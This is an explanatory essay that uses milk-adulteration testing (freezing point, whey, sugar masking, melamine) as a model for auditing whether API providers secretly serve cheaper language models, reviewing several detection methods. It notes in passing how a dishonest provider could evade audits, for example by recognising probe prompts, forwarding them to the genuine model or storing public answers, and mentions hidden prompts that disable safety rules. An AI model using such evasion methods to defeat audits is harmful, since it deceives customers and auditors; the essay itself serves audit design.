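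Repeating the 1977 survey would show whether the milk itself had changed. With 400 supervised samples and a standard deviation of about 4 m°C, the average would be accurate to within about 0.4 m°C, or perhaps 1 m°C allowing for similarities between samples from the same herd or season. Either would be precise enough to tell whether genuine milk now averages 516 or still averages 521. Supervised sampling has a precedent in Germany's previous federal ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Verordnung über die Güteprüfung und Bezahlung der Anlieferungsmilch* (1980), which let officials who suspected added water go to the farm and supervise one complete evening milking and the following morning's.

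## When does the milk test fail, and what does it depend on?

Even a well-chosen limit catches only frauds that make the FPD smaller. Taking out cream or adding whey, the liquid left over from cheese-making, hardly changes it. People who add water can also add something that brings the FPD back to normal. And some milk fails even though nobody has added anything to it.

### Skimming and whey

Skimming cream off whole milk leaves the FPD almost unchanged, because the fat isn't dissolved. Musara and Pote (2014), in *Application of osmometry in quality analysis of milk*, found an average of 290.2 mOsmol/kg in raw milk and 290.8 in skimmed milk, a difference of about 1 m°C. They didn't compare the same milk before and after skimming, but the result is what the chemistry predicts. Skimming is a small problem for dairies, since they measure fat separately and often base their payments on it.

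However, fat can distort the readings of the infrared analysers that estimate the freezing point. In *Freezing point determination of raw milk using Fourier-transform infrared spectroscopy (FTIR)*, Duarte, Lima and colleagues mixed skimmed milk with varying amounts of cream and water, then measured the mixtures with both an infrared analyser and a cryoscope. The two methods agreed closely overall, but a high fat content increased the infrared estimate of freezing point depression (FPD), the opposite of water's effect. If a laboratory uses its cryoscope only on samples that fail the infrared screen, rich milk with a little added water might pass the screen and never be tested with the cryoscope.

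Added whey is a much bigger gap in the test. Cheese-making leaves 80 to 90% of the milk's volume as whey, and many cheese makers have more than they can use. Whey can be 90% cheaper than milk, according to *Desenvolvimento de metodologia analítica para a detecção de adulteração de leite* (Gonzaga, 2021), a Brazilian doctoral thesis. The curd takes most of the fat and of casein, the main milk protein, but nearly all the lactose and much of the salt content stay in the whey. These account for most of the FPD, so whey freezes at about the same temperature as milk.

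Cortez, Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Características físico-químicas e análise sensorial do leite pasteurizado adicionado de água*, added increasing amounts of water or whey to the same pasteurised milk. Brazil's limit at the time was an FPD of 530 on the Hortvet scale, which they also used for their results:

| Amount added | FPD with water (m°C, Hortvet) | FPD with whey (m°C, Hortvet) |
|---|---|---|
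| None | 533 | 535 |
| 1% | 527 | 535 |
| 5% | 504 | 535 |
| 10% | 475 | 534 |
| 20% | 442 | 537 |
| 30% | 404 | 538 |

The milk failed with 1% water but passed with 30% whey. Gonzaga found a similar result with 30 different wheys, 11 made in the laboratory and 19 from cheese makers. Milk containing 10% whey had a normal average FPD of 546 on the same scale.

Other routine measurements were not much help. In the experiment by Cortez and colleagues, density stayed within the legal range, and an ultrasound analyser measured 3.15% protein in the milk with 30% whey, above the legal minimum of 2.9%. That reading was probably too high. Whey contains about 0.84% protein on average, according to research that Gonzaga cites, so the mixture should have had only 2.6 or 2.7%. The analyser gave about the expected value for milk with the same amount of added water, so presumably its calibration doesn't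 suit whey. Fat did fall below the legal minimum, but skimming would also cause that.

Brazil therefore has a separate official test for whey, which looks for a particular peptide (a short chain of amino acids), as Santos, Pereira and colleagues (2023) explain in *Separation and quantification of milk proteins with the addition of cheese whey*. Rennet, the enzyme that most cheese makers use to curdle milk, cuts a protein called kappa-casein in two. One piece goes into the curd, and the other, the 64-amino-acid peptide that the test looks for, stays in the whey. Vera-Bravo, Hernández and colleagues (2022) mixed raw milk with up to 12.5% whey for *Cheese Whey Milk Adulteration Determination Using Casein Glycomacropeptide as an Indicator*. The peptide's signal rose in proportion to the whey and was very weak or absent in milk without whey.

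The peptide test can also be wrong. Bacteria that grow in refrigerated milk cut kappa-casein too, and Gonzaga reports that one of the resulting peptides differs from the whey peptide by a single amino acid. The official method can't separate the two, so milk that has been stored too long may appear to contain whey, and only mass spectrometry can tell the peptides apart. The test can also miss whey, because acidic whey gives a weaker reading, on average half as large according to de Pádua Alves, de Alcântara and colleagues in *Milk adulteration with acidified rennet whey* (2018). Gonzaga proposes looking instead for preservatives that manufacturers put in rennet, and found one of them, sodium benzoate, in 93% of the wheys. This method would miss whey from cheese made with preservative-free rennet.

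### Hiding the water

A cheat can restore the FPD of watered milk by dissolving something else in it. People linked to the dairy trade anonymously sent two unknown substances to researchers at Londrina State University in Brazil, saying that truck drivers put them in milk before adding water. *X-ray diffraction has limited applicability in investigation of milk tampering* (Battaglini, Urbano and colleagues, 2019) identifies the substances as sodium citrate and sucrose (table sugar). The claim about the drivers is hearsay, but both substances do lower the freezing point.

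Sucrose also makes milk denser, so it can offset the effect of water on two routine tests. A simple chemical test detects sucrose, but a general search for foreign substances is harder. Battaglini and colleagues had identified the two samples by X-ray diffraction, which recognises crystals from the way they scatter X-rays. When they added sucrose, sodium citrate and two other substances to milk, freeze-dried it and used the same method, they detected none of them in any amount. A laboratory may therefore have to guess which substance a cheat added before it can test for it.

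Infrared analysers can help with some of this. *Recent Advances in the Determination of Milk Adulterants and Contaminants* (Ceniti, Spina and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which milk with added sucrose absorbed infrared light at two wavelengths where pure milk showed no peak. For plain added water, however, one infrared model had a specificity of only 56.7%, too low to tell watered milk from unwatered. Infrared analysis therefore complements the cryoscope by detecting foreign substances, but it is poor at detecting added water.

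Some traces also have innocent explanations. Duarte and colleagues examined 196 suspicious samples out of 4,000 from farm tanks. They found no added sugar, starch or preservatives, but 12.2% of the samples had high chloride, which could come from added salt or from an inflamed udder, which lets more chloride into the milk. Three quarters of the 196 had a small FPD, and the researchers concluded that most contained added water. The study doesn't show that masking is rare, because well-masked milk would be less likely to look suspicious.

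Adding too much of a masking substance makes the FPD too large. Cortez and colleagues cite a study of 14,771 deliveries to a Brazilian dairy, of which 622 had an abnormal freezing point. In 203 of these, the FPD was larger than normal, between 560 and 600 on the Hortvet scale. Such milk now fails in Brazil, which sets a minimum of 530 and a maximum of 555. All 203 deliveries would pass Britain's limit, which is only a minimum.

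Souring also makes the FPD larger, because bacteria can turn one lactose molecule into four of lactic acid. Musara and Pote measured 466 mOsmol/kg in fermented milk and about 290 in raw milk. Adding 5% water to the raw milk would remove about 15 mOsmol/kg, so less than a tenth of that increase from fermentation would hide it. A dairy can guard against this by measuring acidity. As milk fermented over 48 hours, its pH fell closely in line with the rise in particles (correlation −0.97).

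### Melamine

The freezing point is a *bulk property*, a single number measured on the milk as a whole without identifying what is in it. Total nitrogen is another. Nearly all the nitrogen in milk is in protein, so laboratories commonly estimate protein content by multiplying the nitrogen content by a fixed factor. Adding water lowers the protein content, which buyers who pay for protein will notice.

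In 2008 it emerged that producers in China had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical used to make resins, to watered milk so that it would pass the protein test. Melamine is rich in nitrogen, so it raised the measured protein without adding any protein. Watering had made the milk less nourishing, but melamine also damages the kidneys, and infants who drank formula made from the milk died.

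Laboratories can test for melamine directly. Ceniti and colleagues describe an infrared method that detects less than one part per million. But a laboratory will run such a test only if it already suspects melamine, and the total nitrogen gave no reason to suspect it.

### Genuine milk that fails

*A Statewide Survey of Freezing Points of Authentic Milk Samples* covered 83 samples of genuine herd milk, taken from eight areas of Mississippi over eight months. Of these, 11% fell short of the accepted limit, an FPD of 530 m°C. This is unsurprising, because the limit was only one standard deviation (6 m°C) below the average of 536, and a bell curve would put 16% of genuine samples below that point. Britain's limit is three standard deviations below the average.

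Even with a more lenient limit, some honest farmers would fail the test, because a few herds produce abnormal milk. Tucker mentions an investigation of suspicious results in North Queensland in which authentic samples from at least one farm also had an unusually small FPD, and cites two reports from 1950 of similar cases elsewhere. In Tucker's own survey, the three smallest FPDs in herd milk from a single milking all came from a well-fed purebred herd, so underfeeding is unlikely to explain them. In combined morning and evening milk, another herd had a small FPD during an illness that had halved its production, but the well-fed herd had an equally small one for no apparent reason.

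### Six conditions

These failures and the way dairies run the test suggest six conditions for any test based on a bulk property, whether of milk or a language model.

1. Genuine articles vary little compared with the change that fraud causes. Suppose that a test may fail only 0.14% of genuine samples, as the British rule intends, and should catch a given fraud 95% of the time. On a bell curve, the limit must be 3 standard deviations from the genuine average, and the fraud must move the average another 1.64 beyond the limit. The total is about 4.6 standard deviations. For British farm milk this is 19 m°C, or 3.6% added water. For the single cows in Tucker's survey it is about 7% added water. If Tucker had used solids-not-fat instead of the freezing point, it would have been about 21%, and the test would have been nearly useless.

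2. Every profitable fraud moves the property in a known direction. Added water does this, but whey doesn't, and whey is cheap enough to be worth adding. The freezing point therefore meets this condition only for water, and a country with a whey problem needs a second test. The direction matters because a test with only a minimum will pass anything that pushes the property the other way.

3. Restoring the property is costly or leaves another trace. Sugar is cheap, so the freezing point meets this condition only if the dairy also tests for sugar and other likely masking substances. Total nitrogen failed it badly in 2008, because melamine was cheap and nobody was looking for it. Measuring several properties helps if a cheat can't restore all of them with the same substance.

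4. The sample is what customers receive. Gonzaga notes that farmers, the people who collect the milk and the dairies themselves can all adulterate it. A sample from the farm's tank can't reveal water that a driver adds on the road, and a dairy that tests only incoming milk will not find whey that it adds afterwards. Processing can also add water without any intent to cheat. Cortez and colleagues cite research linking extra water in long-life milk to a heating method that injects steam. NFU describes the British limit as applying to tanker and retail milk, which closes part of this gap.

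5. The reference is independent and current. Britain's 1977 reference was independent but out of date, and its replacement is current but not independent. The reference must also come from the right population. Dairy UK did not extend its new limit to Northern Ireland, because the climate there differs and none of the data came from there.

6. A better test can settle a doubtful result. A cheap *screening test* can then afford some false alarms, because a slower and more accurate *confirmatory test* follows before anyone is punished. The cryoscope does this for errors of the infrared analyser, and mass spectrometry does it for the whey peptide. Finding out why a farm's milk has a small FPD takes a visit to the farm. *Added Water*, guidance from British Columbia, calls for new samples taken there when the FPD is below 535 on the Hortvet scale. If milk from a supervised milking still has a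 small FPD, the cows or their feed are responsible and the farmer has not cheated. If it is normal, the earlier sample probably did contain added water, though the cows may also have eaten or drunk differently that day.

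## Which measurable property of a language model could be tested in this way?

Added water always makes the freezing point depression (FPD) of milk smaller. The ideal number for a language model would likewise always move in one known direction when a provider switched to anything cheaper. Researchers have proposed several numbers that an outsider can measure through an API. Most of them are sensitive to almost any change in the model, so a test based on them can flag a better model or a new type of chip as well as a cheap substitute, without distinguishing between them.

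### The log-probabilities of one token

The method closest to a one-number test comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send an endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider). Even an unchanged model returns slightly different values each time, because a server processes many users' requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic. The researchers therefore repeat the request, average each token's log-probability, and compare the averages with those from an earlier period:

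S = average over all tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|.

If one token's mean went from −0.50 to −0.52 and another's from −2.10 to −1.90, S would be (0.02 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.11. To judge whether that is large, a program pools the replies from both periods, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a larger S. If few splits do, something has probably changed.

To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training some a little further, removing weights from others, and adding random noise to the rest. They report the *AUC*, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and often detected a single step of further training. It did worst on LoRA, a light form of further training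 that changes the weights much less. A set of 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. At GPT-4.1 prices, log-probability tracking with one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions on the same basis.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities, which only 23% of the 710 endpoints that answered through OpenRouter returned. Providers can also make the test more expensive without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, although the test needs only one.

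Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They had no way to confirm these changes. Two providers did not reply to their questions and two more declined to give details. The alarm was deliberately set to detect only large changes. S had to exceed 1.0, meaning that the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and had to be 12 standard deviations above its recent level. Chance is unlikely to explain jumps that large, but some may have a harmless cause. At least one of the 37 looks like a change in how the provider labelled tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same.

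The formula for S discards the sign of each difference, so S has no direction. Keeping the sign would not help, because there is no reason for a cheaper model to give a higher or lower probability to any particular token after the letter "x".

### Prompts where two tokens tie

Some of the same researchers have since found a way to get similar sensitivity from endpoints that return only text. B3IT, the method that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe, relies on prompts for which two tokens tie for first place. Suppose that the raw scores of the top two tokens differ by d. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of the leading one at temperature T is

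1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

With an exact tie, d is zero and the probability is 50% at any temperature. If a small change in the weights raises d to 0.01, the probability at T = 1 becomes 50.25%, and an auditor would need tens of thousands of answers to detect the change. At T = 0.001 the probability becomes 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes easier to detect on prompts with a tie and harder to detect on all others.

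Exact ties are common, even though they should almost never occur. They probably arise because computers round the scores and other users' requests disturb those scores. To find ties, B3IT sends random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. Between 73% and 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one such prompt, depending on how thoroughly the researchers searched.

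The auditor then collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and three new answers to each at every later check. If the model has changed, all three answers to a prompt will usually be the same token. With an unchanged model, this also happens by chance a quarter of the time when two tokens are equally likely, so a test with one prompt would raise far too many false alarms. It would happen on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

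On a benchmark of altered models like the earlier one, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that also used only text cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a trial on 53 commercial endpoints, eight showed lasting changes within 23 days. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public log. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. B3IT flagged this change just as it would have flagged a downgrade.

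As the researchers used them, log-probability tracking and B3IT both detect changes by comparing an endpoint with its own past. They therefore suit a developer's endpoint that an auditor measured on the day of the audit, but they are much less useful for checking a reseller who has never served the genuine model. An auditor could try to compare the reseller's ties with the developer's, but ties depend partly on the hardware and software that serve the model. A prompt that ties at one provider has only 2.4 times the usual odds of tying at another provider of the same model.

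### Agreement on obscure facts

KBF, the method Fang and colleagues used to audit resellers, makes this comparison between providers. It uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, to which the model repeats one particular answer and other models often give a different one. Easy questions are unsuitable because most models answer them alike, and very obscure ones because even the same model gives a different answer each time. In a trial with four models, each repeated its own stored answers 84 to 93% of the time, while the other three gave those answers 44 to 79% of the time. A wrong stored answer identifies a model as well as a correct one, because the test measures agreement with the genuine model rather than accuracy.

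KBF builds a separate set of questions for each model it protects, in a stage called *enrolment*. The genuine model generates obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, such as boiling points, the half-lives of drugs and the release years of programming languages. A program turns each fact into a short question, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126 °C. The program usually drops questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way. It then keeps those that the genuine model answers consistently three times, once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7. The tolerance for a match varies by field, so boiling points may differ by 3 °C, while years must be identical.

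The auditor then puts the whole set to the genuine model again and counts how many answers no longer match. For Claude Opus 4.6, 4.3% of the 681 answers did not match. A single run might give a low rate by chance, so KBF instead uses a 99% upper confidence bound, p₀, which is the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with the result. For Opus, p₀ is about 6.4%.

A suspect endpoint then answers the same questions. If n of its answers are usable and k of them differ from the stored ones, the test computes the probability of k or more differences in n trials that each have probability p₀. The endpoint fails if that probability is below 5%. For Opus, the limit is about 55 differences, or 8%.

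This limit is generous. If the answers varied independently, a genuine Opus endpoint would average 29 differences with a standard deviation of about 5, so the limit would be about five standard deviations from the average, compared with three for British milk. The limit can be this generous because the substitutes are much further from that average.

Fang and colleagues enrolled 16 models from eight families and tested every pair. KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was in the same price class as the advertised model or cheaper, including 12 between models of the same family. None of the 16 genuine endpoints failed. In September 2026 they enrolled 28 models with new questions, and again no genuine endpoint failed. Having no false alarms in 44 trials is a good result, but it is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6.6%, which would be too high for an inspector with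 thousands of endpoints to check. Showing that the rate is as low as the 0.14% intended for milk would take about 2,000 trials without a false alarm.

The test is cheap. Building question sets for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total, and an auditor can reuse the sets. One audit of an endpoint sold as GPT-6 Astra, whose set has 538 questions, costs about $0.67, and one for Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.24.

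Switching to a much weaker model also tends to raise disagreement with the stored answers more than switching to a stronger one. A stronger model can correctly answer many of the questions that a weaker one can, but the reverse isn't true. On the questions built for GPT-4.1-nano, a very cheap model, flagship models gave different answers only 17 to 21% of the time. On the questions built for the flagship models, GPT-4.1-nano gave different answers 72 to 79% of the time. KBF missed 13 of the 85 tested pairs in which the substitute was more expensive than the advertised model.

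An equally strong model from another developer will also fail to match many of the stored answers, so the rise does not prove that the model is weaker. This ambiguity is acceptable in a screening test if a confirmatory test follows.

### Comparing whole answers

KBF reduces each answer to a match or a mismatch. Other tests use the wording itself, so they can also pick up changes that leave the model's knowledge intact. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask an endpoint to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each, and do the same with the genuine weights. They measure how alike two continuations of the same snippet are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is

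average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sets come from the same model, continuations are about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is near zero. The endpoint fails if its result is larger than 95% of the results from comparing the genuine model with itself.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to the text). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven endpoints failed, and some of these were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

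However, this distance has little to do with whether a model is cheaper. One experiment used Llama-3.1-8B as the reference in a harder version of the test, which compares characters instead of tokens. The test had 100% power against the same model quantised to 4 bits, but 75% against Llama-3.1-70B, which has almost nine times as many weights. Models from the same family produced more similar text than models of the same size. The statistic seems to depend more on how a developer trained a model than on how large it is.

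An endpoint can also fail the test because of its settings, even if its weights are unchanged. Fang and colleagues tested 16 genuine endpoints under matching conditions, and only one failed. But when they varied the system prompt, temperature and supporting documents, as honest businesses do, genuine endpoints failed 29 of 30 trials. An auditor therefore has to know an endpoint's exact settings for the test to be useful.

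Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make better use of each paid request if the auditor can run the genuine weights locally. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once and gets 100 answers to each from the local copy. The local copy then scores all the answers. At each position in an answer, it ranks every token in the vocabulary from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so less predictable answers score higher.

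The endpoint's answer to each prompt then has a percentile among the 100 local answers. If the endpoint runs the genuine model, each percentile is equally likely, so the 100 percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. With the percentiles sorted from r₁ to rₙ, it computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

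and the endpoint fails if an even spread would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time.

The researchers varied the substituted share from 0 to 1 and averaged the test's power over this range. Average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantised to 4 bits, between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety rules, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for models quantised to 8 bits. The test fails 5% of honest endpoints by design, so a value of 0.05 means it detected nothing.

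Scoring an answer can be less sensitive to trivial formatting differences than comparing its characters. Hugging Face's commercial endpoint for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer. In repeated trials, the character-based test of Gao and colleagues failed this endpoint every time, while the rank-based test, which scores answers, failed it in 19% of trials. Once the researchers put the space back, the character-based test failed it in only 21% of trials.

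The published rank-based test has no direction. It squares the deviations, so it treats an excess of high percentiles, where the endpoint's answers are unusually surprising, the same as an excess of low ones. An auditor could give it a direction by averaging the percentiles and failing only endpoints with a high average. But a cheap model that writes blander text than the genuine one might well have a low average and so pass.

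A related group of tests, including IRIS from Zhang, Zhang and Qin, prompts models for random numbers or strings and relies on each model producing some more often than others. These biases don't rank models by price or quality either.

### Accuracy with a pass mark

Customers mostly care whether the model still does its job, and accuracy on a set of tasks has a natural direction, since higher is better. The best example of such a test with a published limit comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot releases the models' weights for anyone to serve, and found that results differed widely between hosts.

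Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a host and checks when the model makes a *tool call*, meaning that it asks for an outside program, such as a search engine, instead of answering directly. It compares each decision with that of Moonshot's own API. If both make a call on TP requests, only the host on FP and only Moonshot on FN, the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Moonshot set the limit much as Dairy UK did, by repeatedly measuring the genuine product and leaving a margin. In repeated runs on the official API, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 76% on average and 75.81% at its lowest, and the company set the pass mark at 73%. Another version, K2 0905, averaged 84% with a low of 82.71%, and its pass mark was 80%. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the documentation of a separate testing tool, has adopted the 73% figure as a rough threshold.

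In November 2025, two of 13 outside services and software packages failed for K2 Thinking, with scores of 72.22% and 68.10%, and two of 14 failed for K2 0905, with 69.52% and 50.60%. The 68.10% was for Chutes, whose endpoint made a tool call on 3,657 of the requests, against 1,958 for the official API. This shows a weakness in the scale, because a program that made a call on every request, without reading it, would score about 66%. That is only ten points below the genuine model, so a pass mark three points below the genuine average is already nearly a third of the way down to that score.

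The verifier also checks whether each tool call has the correct format. The official API scored 100%, while some hosts that had passed on F1 scored as low as 72%. Those hosts may still have had the right weights. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used free programs for serving models, scored 76% and 73% with K2 0905. Moonshot recommends that hosts use software that forces the output into the right format, which suggests that much of the gap comes from engineering. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer used the verifier to find faults in how vLLM served Kimi K2.

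Moonshot AI has since extended the test. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, including reading text in images, solving competition mathematics problems and writing software. The mathematics problems require very long answers, which reveal memory faults and quantisation losses that short tests miss. The official API's scores, such as 98.4% on the mathematics, serve as the reference. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. That is a modest amount of computing for a developer certifying its hosts, but a lot for a test that someone should repeat every day.

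Accuracy does not always fall when a provider substitutes a cheaper model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that the ability developers can fit into a given number of weights doubles about every three and a half months, so that a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on common benchmarks. A provider could replace an old flagship with a small new model and get higher scores. Customers might not mind, but the safety audit of the old model would not apply to the new one.

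### How much a model knows

Li argues that better training can teach a small model to reason, but can't remove its need to store facts. No model can work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning. Experiments by other researchers suggest that a model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight, so a smaller model must know fewer facts. This is the closest parallel to milk in the literature, because it gives a reason why a cheaper substitute should move the measurement in one direction.

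The test consists of 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, and the score is the share answered correctly. Across 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of weights (R² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Li also checked whether newer models scored higher than older ones of the same size. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.0013 a month, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They would have risen by 0.0129 a month if knowledge had followed the same trend as other abilities.

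Models scatter widely around the line, so an estimate of size from the score has a 90% interval that extends about threefold in either direction. An auditor can still measure the genuine model's score accurately, but a somewhat smaller substitute may score just as high. If each model's departure from the line is independent, then by a rough calculation a substitute half the size of the genuine model would score lower in about three cases out of four, and one a fifth of the size in about 19 out of 20. The test should catch crude fraud, such as a model with nine billion weights sold as GPT-5, but it can't be relied on for subtler cases.

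A model's size also doesn't fully determine what it costs to run. *Mixture-of-experts* models use only some of their weights for each token, which saves computing. In Li's data, the total number of weights predicted what these models knew better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). A provider might therefore save money, without reducing the amount of knowledge, by switching to a model that has as many weights but does less computing per token.

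An endpoint serving the audited model can also fail the test. A model that refuses to answer gets no credit for questions it could have answered, and Li estimates that refusals can lower the score by tens of percentage points. A cautious system prompt could therefore make the audited model score like a much smaller one. A cheat could also raise a small model's score by connecting it to a search engine or, since the questions are public, by storing the answers, much as someone might add sugar to watered milk to pass the dairy's test.

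### The candidates against the conditions for milk

The table compares the candidate properties on five of the six conditions drawn from the milk test. It omits the condition that a better test must exist to settle doubtful results, because meeting it depends mainly on whether the model's weights are public, whichever property the auditor measures first.

| Property | Variation among honest endpoints | Effect of a cheaper model | How a cheat could restore it | Resemblance to customers' requests | Reference |
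|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | Small for one endpoint over time | No fixed direction | Recognise the one-letter prompt | None | The endpoint's own past |
| Tied tokens (B3IT) | Small over time, larger between providers | No fixed direction | Recognise the one-token prompts | None | The endpoint's own past |
| Agreement on obscure facts (KBF) | Small: no failures in 44 retests | More disagreement, especially if much weaker | Pass these questions to the genuine model, if it can recognise them | Moderate | The official API |
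| Similarity of whole answers (Model Equality Testing) | Large unless settings match | No fixed direction | Recognise repeated prompts | Good, if the auditor uses customers' tasks | Genuine weights or the official API |
| Percentiles of answers (rank-based test) | Fairly small if settings match | No fixed direction | Hard: ordinary prompts, each sent once | Good | The auditor's copy of the weights |
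| Tool-call agreement (Moonshot) | Small on the official API, larger among hosts | Usually lower, but not if the model is as good | Prepare for the public half of the requests | Good for programs that use tools | The official API |
| Amount of factual knowledge | Large if some endpoints refuse more | Lower if the model is much smaller | Search the web or store the answers | Slight | The genuine model's score |

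No candidate meets all the conditions. In theory, the amount of knowledge in a model is the property most likely to fall when a provider cheats, but it varies too much between models of similar size. The detectors based on log-probabilities and ties are the cheapest and most sensitive. They would work well as alarms for an endpoint that an auditor has already measured, but the auditor couldn't tell from their results whether the cause was fraud or a software update.

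KBF is the best candidate for a screening test. It uses the same limit on knowledge as Li's test, but deals with the variation between models by choosing questions to suit each one. This makes it less simple than the freezing-point test, because a dairy can apply one limit to milk from any British herd, whereas KBF needs new questions for every model and, in its standard form, a separate limit too.

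The limit, at least, could perhaps be set the same way for every model. Fang and colleagues also tried a fixed margin above each model's own rate of disagreement. Any margin from four to six percentage points would have caught all 155 substitutions without failing any of the 16 genuine endpoints. At seven points the test missed one substitution, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and at three points one genuine endpoint failed. A rule such as "no more than five points above the genuine model's rate" would be about as simple as the rule for milk, though Fang and colleagues found this range on the same 16 models they tested it on.

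## Where should the limit lie when honest providers differ?

A rule such as "no more than five points above the genuine model's rate" works only if the genuine model has a single rate. It may have one on the official API, but other hosts run the same weights on different chips, with different software and settings, and each of these can change the answers. A limit too tight for this *honest variation* will fail honest providers, while one loose enough to cover all of it may let cheap substitutes pass.

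### What makes honest endpoints differ

Some of the variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work, and the *batch size*, which is how many requests a chip processes together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

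Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most probable token. One reasoning model's score on a 30-problem competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, or about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Doing the arithmetic with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of the variation, but it makes a model slower and more expensive to run.

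The software that serves a model can matter more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, changed only the serving program and kept the weights, chip and requested settings the same. A reasoning model with 7 billion weights solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems with most of the programs but only 62% with Ollama. Much of that gap came from two of Ollama's defaults. It applied a *repetition penalty*, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again, and switching this off raised the score by 11.7 points. It also added a token to the start of each prompt, and removing that raised the score by 7.4 points. Apart from such defaults, differences in how the programs do the arithmetic moved scores by up to about 3.5 points, in no consistent direction.

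The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety rules) differed by 8.9 points depending on which program ran it. An honest host can therefore serve exactly the audited weights and still offer a model less safe than the audit found.

Lower weight precision usually has a smaller effect, at least at 8 bits. Cai and colleagues compared models with their 8-bit versions on school mathematics. Scores fell from 88.4% to 87.5% for Llama-3-70B and from 65.4% to 61.6% for Llama-3-8B. Both drops were smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the original model. Fang and colleagues sent KBF's factual questions to hosts that served two models at 8 or 4 bits, and every host stayed under the limit.

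Providers also choose how to pick tokens. They set the temperature and can exclude unlikely tokens, for instance by considering only the 20 most probable. How much these settings affect the result depends on the test. IRIS, the random-string test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, is meant to be unaffected by temperature changes. It estimated a substituted share of 0.04 for an endpoint where only the temperature had changed, and 0.53 for one with a different model.

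Hidden system prompts are a bigger problem. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird". Adding "You are a helpful assistant" reduced the share of correct identifications by 6 to 9 percentage points, and giving the model a made-up name and character reduced it by 9 to 16. Added prompts have a larger effect on tests that compare whole answers. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that an added prompt made Model Equality Testing fail honest models 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53% of the time. It also found that 33 of 75 endpoints (44%) on OpenRouter departed from the developer's official prompt format, some of them because the host had added a system prompt.

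### Is every difference a breach?

Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare hosts that offered the same model through OpenRouter. For each of three open models, they collected 80 answers to each of two prompts from every host and tested each pair of hosts for a difference. IRIS distinguished 14 of the 15 pairs. It did not distinguish two Llama hosts that both advertised 16-bit weights, though in slightly different number formats.

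For each pair, the researchers reported whichever of the two prompts separated the hosts better. This raises the chance of a false result from 5% to as much as 10%, but even 10% would produce only one or two false results among 15 pairs on average, so most of the differences must be real.

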